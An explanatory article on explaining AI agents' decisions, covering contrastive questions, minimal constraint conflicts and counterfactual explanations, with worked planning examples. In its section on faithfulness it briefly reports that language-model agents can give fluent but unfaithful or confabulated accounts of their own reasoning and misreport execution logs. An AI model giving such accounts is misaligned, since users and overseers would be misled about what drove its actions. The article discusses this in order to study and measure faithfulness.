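# Explaining what AI agents do: counterfactuals, decision-tree policies and reports of uncertainty

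## What there is to explain about an agent

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and observes the result. Examples include warehouse robots, game-playing programs and language models that rebook flights. People who use an agent, supervise it or are affected by its decisions want to know why it took one action and not another, what would have led it to act differently, what it will do next, and how likely it is to be right.

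These questions belong to the field of explainable AI (XAI). Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) trace much of the field's identity to a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*. Expert systems, an earlier generation of rule-based programs, already had to justify their advice, but many early advances in XAI concerned classifiers, which take one input and return one label. An agent makes a series of related decisions to reach a goal, so a method that explains one label can miss most of what matters about the series.

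### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction in an office building, holding a parcel for room 12. A short corridor reaches the room in two steps, but a door halfway along it is open only 40% of the time. A long corridor takes four steps and has no door.

The robot's *state* is the description of the situation on which its choice can depend: where it stands, whether it holds the parcel, whether it has already found the door locked. An *action* is something it can do from there, here a step along one of the corridors. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number through which its designers express what they want. Every step costs 1, and the step that completes the delivery earns 20. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards usually counted for less. With a discount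 factor of 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its weight for each step of delay, and the long corridor has a return of

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + (0.729 × 19) = 11.14.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, either outright or by giving each action a probability. The *Q-value* of an action is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For the long corridor this is the 11.14 just computed. The short corridor returns −1 + (0.9 × 19) = 16.10 if the door is open. If it is locked, the robot has walked to the door and back for nothing and must still go the long way round, which gives −1 − 0.9 + (0.81 × 11.14) = 7.12. The Q-value weighs the two cases by their probabilities:

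(0.4 × 16.10) + (0.6 × 7.12) = 10.71.

The long corridor's Q-value is higher by 0.43, so a policy that picks the highest Q-value sends the robot that way. If the door were open 45% of the time, the short corridor's Q-value would be 11.16 and the robot would take it instead.

In most real problems, the 40% is itself an estimate, there may be millions of states, and a trained agent has only approximate Q-values.

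### Planners, trained policies and language-model agents

What an explanation can draw on depends on how the agent arrives at its choices.

A *planner* receives an explicit description of the problem and computes a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For the robot, the description would include a map, the conditions for each move, a deadline and a minimum battery level. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, argue that this makes planners well suited to explanation. The description specifies the possible actions and the algorithm chooses among them, so an explanation can refer to deadlines and batteries, which the user understands, and leave out the search procedure, which the user probably doesn't. Failures are harder to explain. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that when a planner returns no plan, either the problem has no solution or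 the planner was unable to find one and cannot determine whether one exists. Looking for the constraints responsible makes sense only if the problem has no solution.

A *neural policy* is learned through reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error using the rewards it receives. The weights of a network determine its behaviour, so there is no list of constraints to cite. The information available for an explanation depends on the training method. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes two common methods. A deep Q-network outputs a Q-value for every available action, so an investigator can read the comparison in the robot example directly from its output. Proximal policy optimisation trains the policy directly, so anyone who wants Q-values for the rejected actions must estimate them separately. A simulator helps with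 either method, because it lets an investigator return to a state, force a different action and watch what follows. There may be no simulator for agents trained on a fixed set of records, as happens in healthcare.

A *language-model agent* uses a large language model (LLM) to reason. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the perception, memory and tools that surround the model, and the loop that feeds the result of each action back in. Such an agent might deliver the parcel by reading a calendar, querying the building's door system and sending a porter a message. Because a tool call can contain almost any text, the agent has too many possible actions for a short list, and it usually has no Q-values to inspect. Outsiders can often get only the log of the run.

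Most people now use the word "agent" to mean a tool-using LLM agent, and *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) calls these agents the dominant paradigm. Much of the literature on explanation developed around the other two kinds. The overview by Baier and colleagues divides its subject into planning, reinforcement learning and robotics, and the largest survey of explainable reinforcement learning covers papers only through 2024. Methods that need only an agent's outputs are fairly easy to apply to LLM agents, but methods that need constraints or Q-values can be applied only if someone builds a model of the task around the agent.

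### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a label

An action may bring its benefit hours later. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep the network within its thermal limits during the evening peak. It had to act early because by evening the load left no room to rearrange the flows. Attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output, don't provide this kind of reason. They can show which part of a camera image influenced a left turn but, as Baier and colleagues observe, not how the turn serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle its consequences.

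Later actions also depend on earlier ones, so mistakes accumulate. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, had a language model check the logs of 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent for several types of error. The agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53% of the failed runs, compared with 19% of the successful ones. Runs with this error succeeded 38% of the time, and runs without it 74%. With so few runs, and labels from another model, this shows only an association. It is consistent with the pattern the paper describes, in which the early steps look reasonable while the agent's record drifts from the facts, until a late tool call does damage that the agent cannot undo. In such a run, an explanation of the late call alone would point to the wrong step.

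The scope of a question about an agent can be a single action ("Why did you turn left?"), a trajectory ("Why did this delivery take forty minutes?") or the whole policy ("Do you always avoid that corridor?"). In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorted the literature by these targets and counted 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences, with some papers in more than one group. Saulières suggests that the reason may be the influence of classifier research, which explains either a single output or the whole model. The shortage of work on sequences is awkward for people investigating incidents, because they have a whole trajectory to explain.

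Agents also abandon plans partway through. Two of the six questions Fox and colleagues list for planners are why the agent needs a new plan now, and why it does not need one even though something unexpected has happened.

### Contrastive questions and foils

Someone who asks why the robot took the long corridor usually has in mind something else it could have done. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and concluded that when people ask why an event P happened, they are asking why P happened rather than some Q. This is called a *contrastive question*, where P is the *fact* and Q is the *foil*. The foil often goes unspoken. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers the first question but not the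 second, since being hot would also explain turning on the air conditioning.

The argument behind this is that people ask for explanations when they are surprised, having expected Q and observed P. Contrast also makes the answer shorter. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", one can mention the six legs and leave out eyes, wings and stingers. In the robot's case, the answer to "Why the long corridor rather than the short one?" is about the door, while the answer to "Why the long corridor rather than staying put?" is about the parcel. Miller adds that giving complete accounts of both the fact and the foil wastes the chance to give a shorter answer, because the questioner wants the difference between them. Giving only the numbers is not enough either, because the fact that 11.14 exceeds 10.71 leaves out the door.

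People sometimes confuse foils with counterfactuals. A foil is a different *outcome* (the robot takes the short corridor), while a counterfactual changes a *cause* (the door is open 45% of the time). A counterfactual explanation finds a smallest change to the situation that would have produced the foil.

Fox and colleagues describe the same pattern in planning. A user who asks "Why did you do A?" often means "I would have done B", so they propose forcing B into the plan, replanning from there and comparing the results. The comparison needs an agreed measure. If the planner minimised time but the user cares about money, A and B may both be right, and the explanation is the difference in measures.

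Some philosophers doubt that all why-questions are contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some questions are about plain facts, which people ask out of curiosity and which call for an unbroken causal story. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who doubts the claim and thinks traditional theories of explanation could accommodate it anyway. The disagreement matters little for the design of explanations, since even the sceptics agree that people ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens.

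A more practical worry is that people may seldom ask *why*. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would put to the robot. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and 28% of those named an alternative, so explicit contrasts made up less than 3% of all questions. On a five-point scale of importance, why-questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest score of any category. Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, scored highest, at 4.01. The study probably understates the demand for reasons, because surprise prompts people to ask why and the robots in the videos mostly did their chores without incident. Still, a system that answers only contrastive questions would leave most of these people's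 questions unanswered.

### Readable models and faithful explanations

Some policies need no separate explanation because a person can read them. The rule "If the door is open less than 45% of the time, take the long corridor" is one example, and a small decision tree is another. Researchers call such models *intrinsically* interpretable. *Post-hoc* methods produce an explanation after training, for a model that nobody can read. One popular post-hoc method trains a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the complex one. A surrogate decision tree looks just like a tree that runs the robot, but its reader learns about the real policy only where the two agree. *Fidelity* measures how often they choose the same action. Even a tree that does run the robot is a limited explanation, because it shows the 45% threshold but not the reason for it, which is the extra distance the robot has to walk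 back when the door is locked.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what determined the behaviour. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Miller notes that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more persuasive explanation might serve better than the true cause. Such an explanation may not help the person who asked, who wanted to understand the decision.

Language models make the problem worse, because they write fluent reasons whether or not they have access to the real ones. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a robot's question-answering module may confabulate if it lacks the execution records. An LLM agent's written reasoning is not a safe substitute for those records, because it is self-reported and can diverge from what drove the behaviour, as Chaduvula and colleagues note.

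A language model can also misreport an agent's run when it has the complete log. Vineis and colleagues gave a model such a log and a form that asked, for each step, what the agent treated as settled and what evidence it had. For one type of agent, the model's entries matched a human annotator's 7.5% of the time, with any discrepancy counted as an error. A procedure that used the same model but checked each entry against the log matched 90% of the time. The comparison covered about a dozen runs. Checking makes the report faithful to the log, but not necessarily to the causes of the agent's behaviour, because the log does not record why the agent's model produced the text it did. The usual test of faithfulness is to remove whatever the explanation names and see whether the behaviour changes.

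### Matching questions to methods

In practice, the choice of method depends on the question and on how much access the agent's owner gives an investigator. For planners, the constraints are available. Q-values have to be read from inside a trained agent or estimated separately. With a simulator, the investigator can rerun the agent. If the agent is behind a commercial interface, the investigator may have only its outputs.

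| Question | Method | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Why this? | Planner: trace which later action or goal the step makes possible | The plan and the conditions for each action |
| | Neural policy: compare the Q-values of the available actions, or read a decision tree that imitates the policy | Q-values; for the tree, the policy's outputs in many states |
| | LLM agent: tie each action to the evidence in the log | Outputs only |
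| Why not that? | Planner: add the foil and find a minimal conflict, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, though they can once any one is removed | Constraints |
| | Neural policy: force the foil, let the policy continue and compare the two trajectories | Simulator |
| What would have changed it? | Planner: inverse optimisation, which finds the smallest change to the problem's parameters that makes the foil's plan the best one | Constraints and costs |
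| | Neural policy: search for the nearest state in which the policy picks the foil | The policy's outputs; a simulator to check that the state can occur |
| What will it do next? | Demonstrations chosen with a model of what the observer already believes | Simulator and reward function |
| | A decision tree that imitates the policy | The policy's outputs, usually with a simulator; Q-values help |
| How sure is it? | Neural policy: measure how far several separately trained estimates disagree | Q-values and the means to train more than once |
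| | LLM agent: ask for a stated confidence, or repeat the task and count how often the results agree | Outputs only |

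## Finding the constraints that ruled out an alternative plan

Many planning agents rely on a *solver*, a general-purpose program that searches for the plan that best meets an objective while satisfying a list of constraints. To answer "Why not B?", one can add a constraint that forces B into the plan and run the same solver again. If no plan can include B, the explanation is a minimal conflict, which is a set of constraints that together rule B out but would no longer do so if any one were removed. If a plan with B exists but is worse, the explanation is what B displaces and how much worse the plan scores on the objective.

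### A robot with an hour of battery

Suppose a robot has 60 minutes of battery and three possible jobs, each of which it can do once. Job A takes 40 minutes and is worth 8 points, B takes 30 minutes and is worth 6, and C takes 20 minutes and is worth 4. The best plan is A and C, which uses the full hour and is worth 12.

A user asks why the robot isn't doing B. If the plan must include B, the best option is B and C, worth 10, so B replaces A and the plan loses 2 points. The two plans might also differ for other reasons, so we check whether including B requires dropping A. Requiring both A and B gives no solution, because together they take 70 minutes.

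Now suppose A is compulsory. Forcing B then makes the problem unsolvable, so there is no second plan to compare with the first. The model has three constraints: A is compulsory, the battery lasts 60 minutes, and if the robot does C, it must do C last. The user's question adds a fourth, that the robot must do B.

The *deletion algorithm* finds the conflict among the constraints. It removes each constraint in turn and has the solver check whether the remaining ones have a solution. It puts the constraint back if they do and otherwise leaves it out permanently.

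| Constraint removed | Constraints still in force | Is there a solution? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compulsory | 60 minutes, C last, B forced | Yes: B and C | Keep |
| 60 minutes | A compulsory, C last, B forced | Yes: A, B and C | Keep |
| C last | A compulsory, 60 minutes, B forced | No: A and B take 70 minutes | Drop |
| B forced | A compulsory, 60 minutes | Yes: A and C | Keep |

The rule about C isn't needed for the conflict, and the other three constraints are the minimal conflict. The robot has to do A, which leaves 20 minutes of battery, but B takes 30.

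The algorithm drops a constraint only if the remaining ones are still unsolvable, so the final set is unsolvable too. Every constraint in that set is also necessary, because the problem had a solution when the algorithm tested removing it, and dropping other constraints later cannot invalidate that solution.

This method takes one solver call per constraint, four in this example. Each call only checks whether any plan exists and doesn't look for the best one, so it is often quicker than solving the original problem. But a realistic model can have hundreds or thousands of constraints.

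### Certificates for satellite schedules

In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) of the company Serana AI applies this procedure to satellites that photograph the Earth. A satellite can accept an order for a picture only if it has room to store the data and later passes a ground station where it can send the data. Each constraint in the model has a tag such as "storage" or "downlink", so the solver's output can be translated into terms an operator knows. Khan calls the explanations *certificates* because anyone with the model can check them.

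The test was a single schedule with three satellites, ten orders and one ground station, on Svalbard in the Arctic. Two of the satellites never pass within reach of the station. The third does, but it starts with 1.6 GB of free storage, and each order needs 1.8 GB. The scheduler accepted one order. Two others were possible but would have displaced more valuable work, and seven were impossible. For those seven, the deletion algorithm found conflicts of 2.1 constraints on average and 3 at most, out of the 110 in the model.

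The seven certificates cite 15 constraints in total. Khan confirmed that each was a genuine constraint of the model, that the set it belonged to was unsolvable, and that the constraint was necessary. Khan then changed the problem in line with each certificate, for example by adding storage, and all seven orders became possible. The explanations were also identical across eight runs with different random seeds. As Khan acknowledges, the algorithm guarantees by construction that the constraints pass these checks and that the explanations don't vary with the seed, so changing the problem is the more informative test.

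For comparison, Khan built a *post-hoc* explainer modelled on earlier work on satellites. It inspects the finished schedule without access to the solver, picks the most promising opportunity for each rejected order and lists what blocks it. For two of the seven orders, it gave a cause that made no difference. It listed a missing ground-station contact, although the lack of storage would have blocked the order anyway, so arranging another contact would not have helped.

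For three orders, either type of satellite could have taken the picture, but one type had no contact with the station and the other had too little storage. The orders were impossible only because both problems occurred together, yet the post-hoc explainer reported only the missing contact each time. This error is less harmful than Khan suggests, because solving either problem makes the order possible. An operator who arranged a contact would succeed, but would not learn that 0.2 GB of extra storage would also be enough.

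The comparison is small, and its design favours the certificates. The 29% figure represents two orders. Khan designed both the schedule and the rival explainer, and the rival was scored against the certificates as the correct answers. No satellite operators took part.

Khan also measured running times on larger, synthetic problems. The time per certificate rose from 0.18 seconds with 25 orders to 11.3 seconds with 200, and explaining every impossible order in the largest problem took 14 minutes. Khan gives the number of solver calls as the number of constraints multiplied by the size of the conflict, but a single pass of the deletion algorithm needs fewer.

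### Writing the question into a planning model

Forcing B is easy when the model is a list of equations. Planners for robots often use a description of actions instead, which states what must be true before each action, what the action changes, and which goals must be true when the plan ends. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) how to write users' questions into such a description, so that an ordinary planner can solve the altered problem. To force an action, they invent a fact that only this action makes true and add it to the goals. To confine an action to a certain period, they invent a fact that starts true, becomes false if the action happens outside the period, and must still be true when the plan ends.

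To find out which questions to support, they showed plans to 15 people who knew the rules of the task and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were why-questions, a far larger share than Wachowiak and colleagues found for household robots. This is probably because the participants were examining plans for a task whose rules they already understood. In 75 of the questions, the foil was simply that the robot would not perform the action.

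The main example is a team of two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, which have to move two pallets. In the original plan, which takes 20.0 minutes, Tom stops at the second pallet's shelf but leaves without the pallet, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it. If Tom must load it, the plan takes 23.5 minutes, and Jerry spends 11 minutes waiting for Tom to finish at the shelf where Jerry has to unload.

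A forced action can also serve no purpose in the plan. When the question was why Tom does not prepare shelf 4, the planner added that action near the start and then continued much as before, without using shelf 4 later. This plan took 23.0 minutes. When Krarup and colleagues required the action to contribute to a goal, the plan took 29.0 minutes. The suggestion therefore adds 3 minutes to the original plan if the user only meant that Tom should prepare the shelf, and 9 minutes if the user meant that preparing it should contribute to a goal.

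They also generated 840 altered problems from standard planning benchmarks, and some of the results could not be classed as either "impossible" or "worse". In 86 cases, the planner found no plan within the time limit but did not prove that none existed, and without such a proof there is no conflict to extract. In other cases the forced plan was better than the original, so the correct answer to "Why not B?" is that the planner missed a better plan. The largest improvement took 85 time units off a plan of 256.

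Twenty volunteers used the system to examine the warehouse plan. Half saw the old and new plans with the differences highlighted, and half saw them without highlighting. The median response to whether the explanations were satisfying was "somewhat agree" with highlighting and neutral without it. More usefully, several participants wrote that they wanted the rules behind the plan or the logic behind a particular action, neither of which a comparison of two plans supplies.

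### Plans that affect many people

When a plan serves many people, granting one person's request can change what everyone else gets, which makes the list of differences between the two plans long. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, therefore add a penalty for every change to the original plan. In their example, several people share a storage depot, and Alice asks why her bed is not in it. Including her bed, which is worth 2, would mean removing Bob's, which is worth 4, so the total value would fall by 2.

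If the penalty is too heavy, the solver may accept a poorer plan just to keep changes small, and the explanation will then overstate how much the request worsens the plan.

Zehtabi and colleagues tested these explanations on 207 computer science students, who imagined that the plan had treated them badly. Some students learned only the total loss, and others saw every change and whom it affected. A control group read "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". In the depot problem, satisfaction with the plan averaged 1.52 on a five-point scale before any explanation. Afterwards it was 1.58 in the control group, 2.20 among those who learned only the total loss and 2.77 among those who saw every change. The desire to complain was initially 4.32, and afterwards it was 2.97 among those who saw every change.

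People were still dissatisfied on average, which is reasonable because the plan had not changed. A more serious limitation is that the study measured how people felt about the plan, not whether they understood it. A reduced desire to complain is good only if the plan deserved acceptance, but an explanation that discouraged justified complaints would have scored just as well.

A second study, with 40 people, compared the contrastive explanation with a counterfactual one, which named changes to the inputs. Participants had less desire to complain about the depot plan after the contrastive explanation (3.05) than after the counterfactual one (3.81). The two explanations did equally well for a wedding seating plan.

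### Putting a conflict into words

Comparing plans shows how much value is lost by including B, but not why. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) find the reason by adding a constraint that the new plan must be at least as good as the original. If B is possible but worse, the solver returns a conflict, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together. For the robot with no compulsory jobs, the conflict consists of "60 minutes", "B forced" and "worth at least 12". If the conflict does not include the constraint on quality, B is impossible. If there is no conflict, a plan with B is as good as the one the user received.

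Their method, LLMxMIP, then has a language model write the explanation. One test problem is choosing courses for a six-semester degree that starts in autumn. A student asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4. The conflict contains the student's question and eight constraints. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, runs only in autumn and requires one of two other courses first. Both run only in spring and require Programming Fundamentals. A student who took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4 could take one of them in semester 6 at the earliest, leaving no autumn semester for Operating Systems Programming.

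A list of eight constraints does not show how they are related, so LLMxMIP builds a *graph of reasons*. The graph links two constraints whenever they involve the same decision, such as whether to take a certain course in a certain semester. A template turns each constraint into a sentence, and the language model receives the sentences together with the links.

Lera-Leri and colleagues measured completeness, the share of a conflict's reasons that the text mentions. They compared 65 pairs of explanations for each of two problems. Completeness was 84% with the graph and 64% with the list alone in degree planning, and 85% and 69% in project scheduling. The graph made little difference for conflicts with fewer than five reasons and helped most for those with five to ten.

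Even 84% leaves a gap, because every constraint in a minimal conflict is needed to prove that B was ruled out. An explanation can also mention every reason but connect them incorrectly. The researchers chose gpt-4o as the language model in March 2025, and current models would probably omit less. The degree-planning explanations are also hard to read. A standard formula estimated that they require about 21 years of formal education, but they are intended for undergraduates. Lera-Leri and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on students.

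The case for using a solver is clearest when the question rests on a false assumption. The researchers gave a language model only the degree plan and the data, and asked why Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 3. Its answer was that placing the course there would violate the prerequisites of other courses. In fact, the solver found no conflict, and semester 3 would have been just as good.

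### Several conflicts, and long ones

A problem can contain more than one minimal conflict, but the deletion algorithm finds only one. Suppose jobs A and B both need a trolley that the robot can use for only one job. If A is compulsory, the trolley and the battery each rule out B. If the algorithm tests the battery constraint first, it will drop that constraint because the trolley still makes the problem unsolvable, and the explanation will be about the trolley. If it tests the trolley constraint first, the explanation will be about the battery. Both explanations are correct, but a user who fits a larger battery after reading the second will find that B is still impossible. After acting on a conflict, the user should therefore solve the problem again and extract another conflict if B is still ruled out. Khan's runs with different random seeds would not have revealed this weakness, because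 the seed does not change the order in which the deletion algorithm tests the constraints.

A minimal conflict is also not necessarily the smallest one. A conflict of ten constraints can be minimal even if the same problem contains another with three. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) compared the conflicts that a commercial solver returns by default with the smallest ones. They were the same size in about 70% of cases, and the smallest conflict was smaller by more than two constraints in only 7%. Finding the smallest conflict took about 40,000 times as long on average, so it is seldom worth the wait.

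Even the smallest conflict can be too long to understand all at once. One remedy is a *step-wise explanation*, which derives one simple fact at a time from a few constraints until it reaches a contradiction. For the robot, the first step is that A leaves 20 minutes of battery, and the second is that B doesn't fit into 20 minutes. Computing good steps used to be very slow, because each one required repeated calls to a solver.

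In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) start from the proof that a certifying solver records as it works so that another program can check its answer. Most people can't read such a proof, but it contains a chain of reasoning. Bleukx and colleagues remove the steps that nothing later depends on, replace the solver's internal constraints with the user's own, and keep only intermediate results that concern a single variable. They can then shorten the list of reasons for each step by searching it for a minimal conflict.

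With only the basic trimming, this was about 100 times faster than the previous method on Sudokus and scheduling problems, and even the slowest variant was at least 10 times faster. For scheduling problems with an impossible deadline, the best variant's explanations took 2.2 steps on average, about the same as the older method's, but for unsolvable Sudokus they took 63, compared with 37. Nobody has shown that people can follow an explanation that long, since the evaluation counted steps and constraints and involved no readers.

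### When the model is wrong

A conflict can follow correctly from the planner's model and still be wrong about the robot. For example, if the battery actually lasts 70 minutes, the robot could do both A and B. The explanation may still be useful, because the conflict includes "60 minutes" and a technician who knows the battery can spot the mistake. A wrong point value is harder to notice, because a user who sees only "worth at least 12" cannot tell that the loss of 2 points depends on A being worth 8. Krarup and colleagues accept that a user may question a planner at length and then reasonably reject all its plans, because the user and the planner have different models of the task.

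Constraints missing from the model are even harder to detect, because they can't appear in a conflict. Khan's scheduler, for example, discards opportunities with too much forecast cloud before it builds the model. Suppose an order is impossible because one opportunity is too cloudy and there isn't enough storage for the other. The deletion algorithm can report only the storage constraint, so the operator won't learn from the conflict that accepting a cloudier picture was also an option.

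## Finding the smallest change that would have produced a different plan

A minimal conflict identifies the constraints that ruled out an alternative, but not how much any of them would have to change to allow it. Knowing that the battery lasts 60 minutes is less useful to a technician than knowing that B would fit if the battery lasted 70. The second statement is a counterfactual explanation.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced this kind of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 a year but would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant learns what the decision depended on without needing to understand the lender's model. Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next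 time. They took the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy, meaning the world that differs least from the real one while still producing the other outcome.

A program can compute such changes from a planner's constraints and costs. If no plan can include the foil, the program loosens constraints until one can. If a plan with the foil exists but is worse than the agent's plan, the program uses inverse optimisation to find the smallest change that would make a plan with the foil best.

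### Loosening constraints until the foil fits

Suppose job A is compulsory and the user insists on B. To find out how much battery the robot would need, we can remove the battery limit, then put it back and lower it in steps of 10 minutes. The solver still finds a plan at 70 minutes but not at 60, so the battery would have to last 70 minutes.

*Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (Gupta, Genç and O'Sullivan, 2022) turns this idea into an algorithm called CounterFactualXplain. For each user constraint, the algorithm needs a list of weaker versions, ending with no constraint at all. The foil counts as a fixed constraint, so the algorithm can't weaken it. The algorithm starts with every user constraint fully relaxed. Taking one constraint at a time, it tightens each step by step until it reaches the user's original version or the next step would leave no solution.

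Their example is a shopper who wants a Lenovo laptop with a screen of at least 15 inches, at least 512 MB of memory and at least 10 hours of battery life. There are five laptops to choose from:

| Brand | Screen (inches) | Memory (MB) | Battery (hours) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 15.4 | 1,024 | 2.2 | $1,499.99 |
| Sony | 11.1 | 1,024 | 11.0 | $2,349.99 |
| Lenovo | 15.0 | 512 | 10.0 | $2,616.99 |
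| HP | 15.0 | 512 | 4.5 | $785.99 |
| Lenovo | 14.0 | 512 | 4.5 | $1,899.00 |

Only the $2,616.99 laptop meets all four requirements. The shopper asks why it costs more than $2,000, which makes a price of at most $2,000 the foil. The algorithm then takes seven steps:

1. It requires a Lenovo, which leaves two laptops under $2,000.
2. It requires a screen of at least 11.1 inches, and both remain.
3. It raises this to 14 inches, and both remain.
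4. It raises this to 15 inches, the shopper's original requirement, and only the 15.4-inch laptop remains.
5. It requires 512 MB of memory, which that laptop has.
6. It requires 2.2 hours of battery life, which that laptop also has.
7. It tries 4.5 hours, and no laptop remains.

The explanation is that the shopper could have a laptop for under $2,000 by accepting 2.2 hours of battery life instead of 10.

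The pseudocode starts with an empty explanation, and the paper's trace of the example shows when to add to it. The explanation stays empty until step 7 fails, when the algorithm adds the last battery requirement that worked. An implementation should therefore record a constraint whenever the algorithm stops before restoring the user's original version, including when the constraint stays fully relaxed because even its weakest version fails.

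The answer depends on the order in which the algorithm takes the constraints. Here are three of the possible orders for the same shopper:

| Order | What the shopper must accept | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Brand, screen, memory, battery | 2.2 hours of battery life | Lenovo, 15.4 inches, $1,499.99 |
| Battery, brand, screen, memory | 4.5 hours and a 14-inch screen | Lenovo, 14 inches, $1,899.00 |
| Battery, screen, memory, brand | 4.5 hours and any brand | HP, 15 inches, $785.99 |

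Each answer is minimal in the sense that tightening any requirement by one more step would leave no laptop. To say which change is smallest, we would need to know how many hours of battery life the shopper would trade for an inch of screen. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the 14-inch laptop might count as closer to the original one. The algorithm gives up least on the constraints it processes first, so their order works as a ranking of priorities, and it makes sense to ask the user for it.

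*Counterfactual Explanation through Constraint Relaxation* (Gupta, O'Sullivan and Quesada, 2025) describes a revised version of the algorithm that first keeps every constraint that fits in its original form. It then relaxes only the others and tightens them again in no fixed order. For the shopper, it would always keep the brand, screen and memory, because the 15.4-inch Lenovo satisfies all three, and it would always arrive at 2.2 hours. The order no longer matters in this example, but in other problems it can still affect which constraints the algorithm keeps. The revised version also can't suggest the 14-inch laptop, which some shoppers would prefer.

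The advantage over dropping constraints varies with the problem. The revised version was tested on 465 scheduling problems whose constraints described how pairs of tasks relate in time. When every constraint required one task to finish before another started, the algorithm seldom found a useful way to weaken a constraint without dropping it. When the constraints were a random mixture, such as "these tasks overlap" or "these tasks start together", it weakened at least one in every problem. In a worked example with 16 constraints, it kept five, weakened five and dropped six. Eleven changes are a lot for one explanation, even if none of them is avoidable given the others. A user study is still to come.

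### Making the foil's plan the best one

If no job is compulsory, the robot can already do B, but only in a plan worth 10 points instead of 12. Relaxing constraints doesn't help here, so we need to find what would make a plan with B the best.

Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck formulated this as the *nearest counterfactual explanation problem* in *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR* (2021). Let *c* be the list of current values, here the points for each job, and let *d* be a list of new values. The problem is to

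minimise ‖*d* − *c*‖, subject to: (best total under *d* among plans with the foil) = (best total under *d* among all plans).

The expression ‖*d* − *c*‖ measures the size of the change, usually as the sum of the absolute differences. The condition requires some plan with the foil to be at least as good as every other plan.

If only B's value can change, we can find the counterfactual from the previous section's comparison of plans, without searching. The best plan scores 12, and the best plan that includes B scores 10, a difference of 2. Each extra point for B adds one point to every plan that includes B and nothing to the others, so if B were worth 8 points instead of 6, a plan with B would tie for best.

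Some decisions are numbers, such as the date of a medical appointment. Korikov and colleagues consider a scheduler that multiplies each patient's waiting time by a score for medical urgency and minimises the total. A patient with a score of 3 has an appointment in three months and asks why it isn't next month. Raising the patient's score increases the total for every schedule, but most for those in which this patient waits longest. A higher score therefore never makes an early appointment less favourable relative to a later one. This allows a binary search, which tries the middle score in the range and discards half the range each time. Searching 1,000 possible scores takes about ten rounds. The patient would learn that a score of 5 would have meant an appointment next month.

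### Questions about several decisions

A user may also ask about several decisions at once. Korikov and Beck (2021) showed how to answer such questions in *Counterfactual Explanations via Inverse Constraint Programming*. Standard inverse optimisation starts from one complete plan, but a question that fixes only some decisions usually leaves many plans open. They proved that the problem can nevertheless be solved in two steps, provided that only the values attached to the decisions in the question may change:

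1. Find the best plan with the foil under the current values.
2. Use inverse optimisation to make that plan the best overall.

This works because the decisions in the question are the same in every plan that contains the foil. Changing the values attached to those decisions adds the same amount to each of these plans, so the best of them stays the best.

Suppose the user asks why the robot does C rather than B. The foil is that it does B and not C. In step 1, the only such plan is B alone, worth 6, because A doesn't fit alongside B. Step 2 alternates between two problems. The *master problem* is to find the smallest change to the values of B and C that makes B alone at least as good as every rival plan found so far. The *subproblem* is to solve the robot's original problem with those new values. If the solution is a better plan than B alone, it becomes another rival and the loop continues.

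| Round | Value of B | Value of C | B alone | Best plan | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | A and C, worth 12 | Add A and C as a rival |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 | B and C, worth 16 | Add B and C as a rival |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Several plans tie at 8, including B alone | Stop |

In round 2, the master problem raises B's value to 12 so that doing A and C is no longer better than doing B alone, but this also raises the value of doing B and C. The robot has time for C whenever it does B, so leaving C out can be optimal only if C is worth nothing. B must then be worth at least 8, the value of A. If every job must be worth at least one point, this question has no counterfactual explanation.

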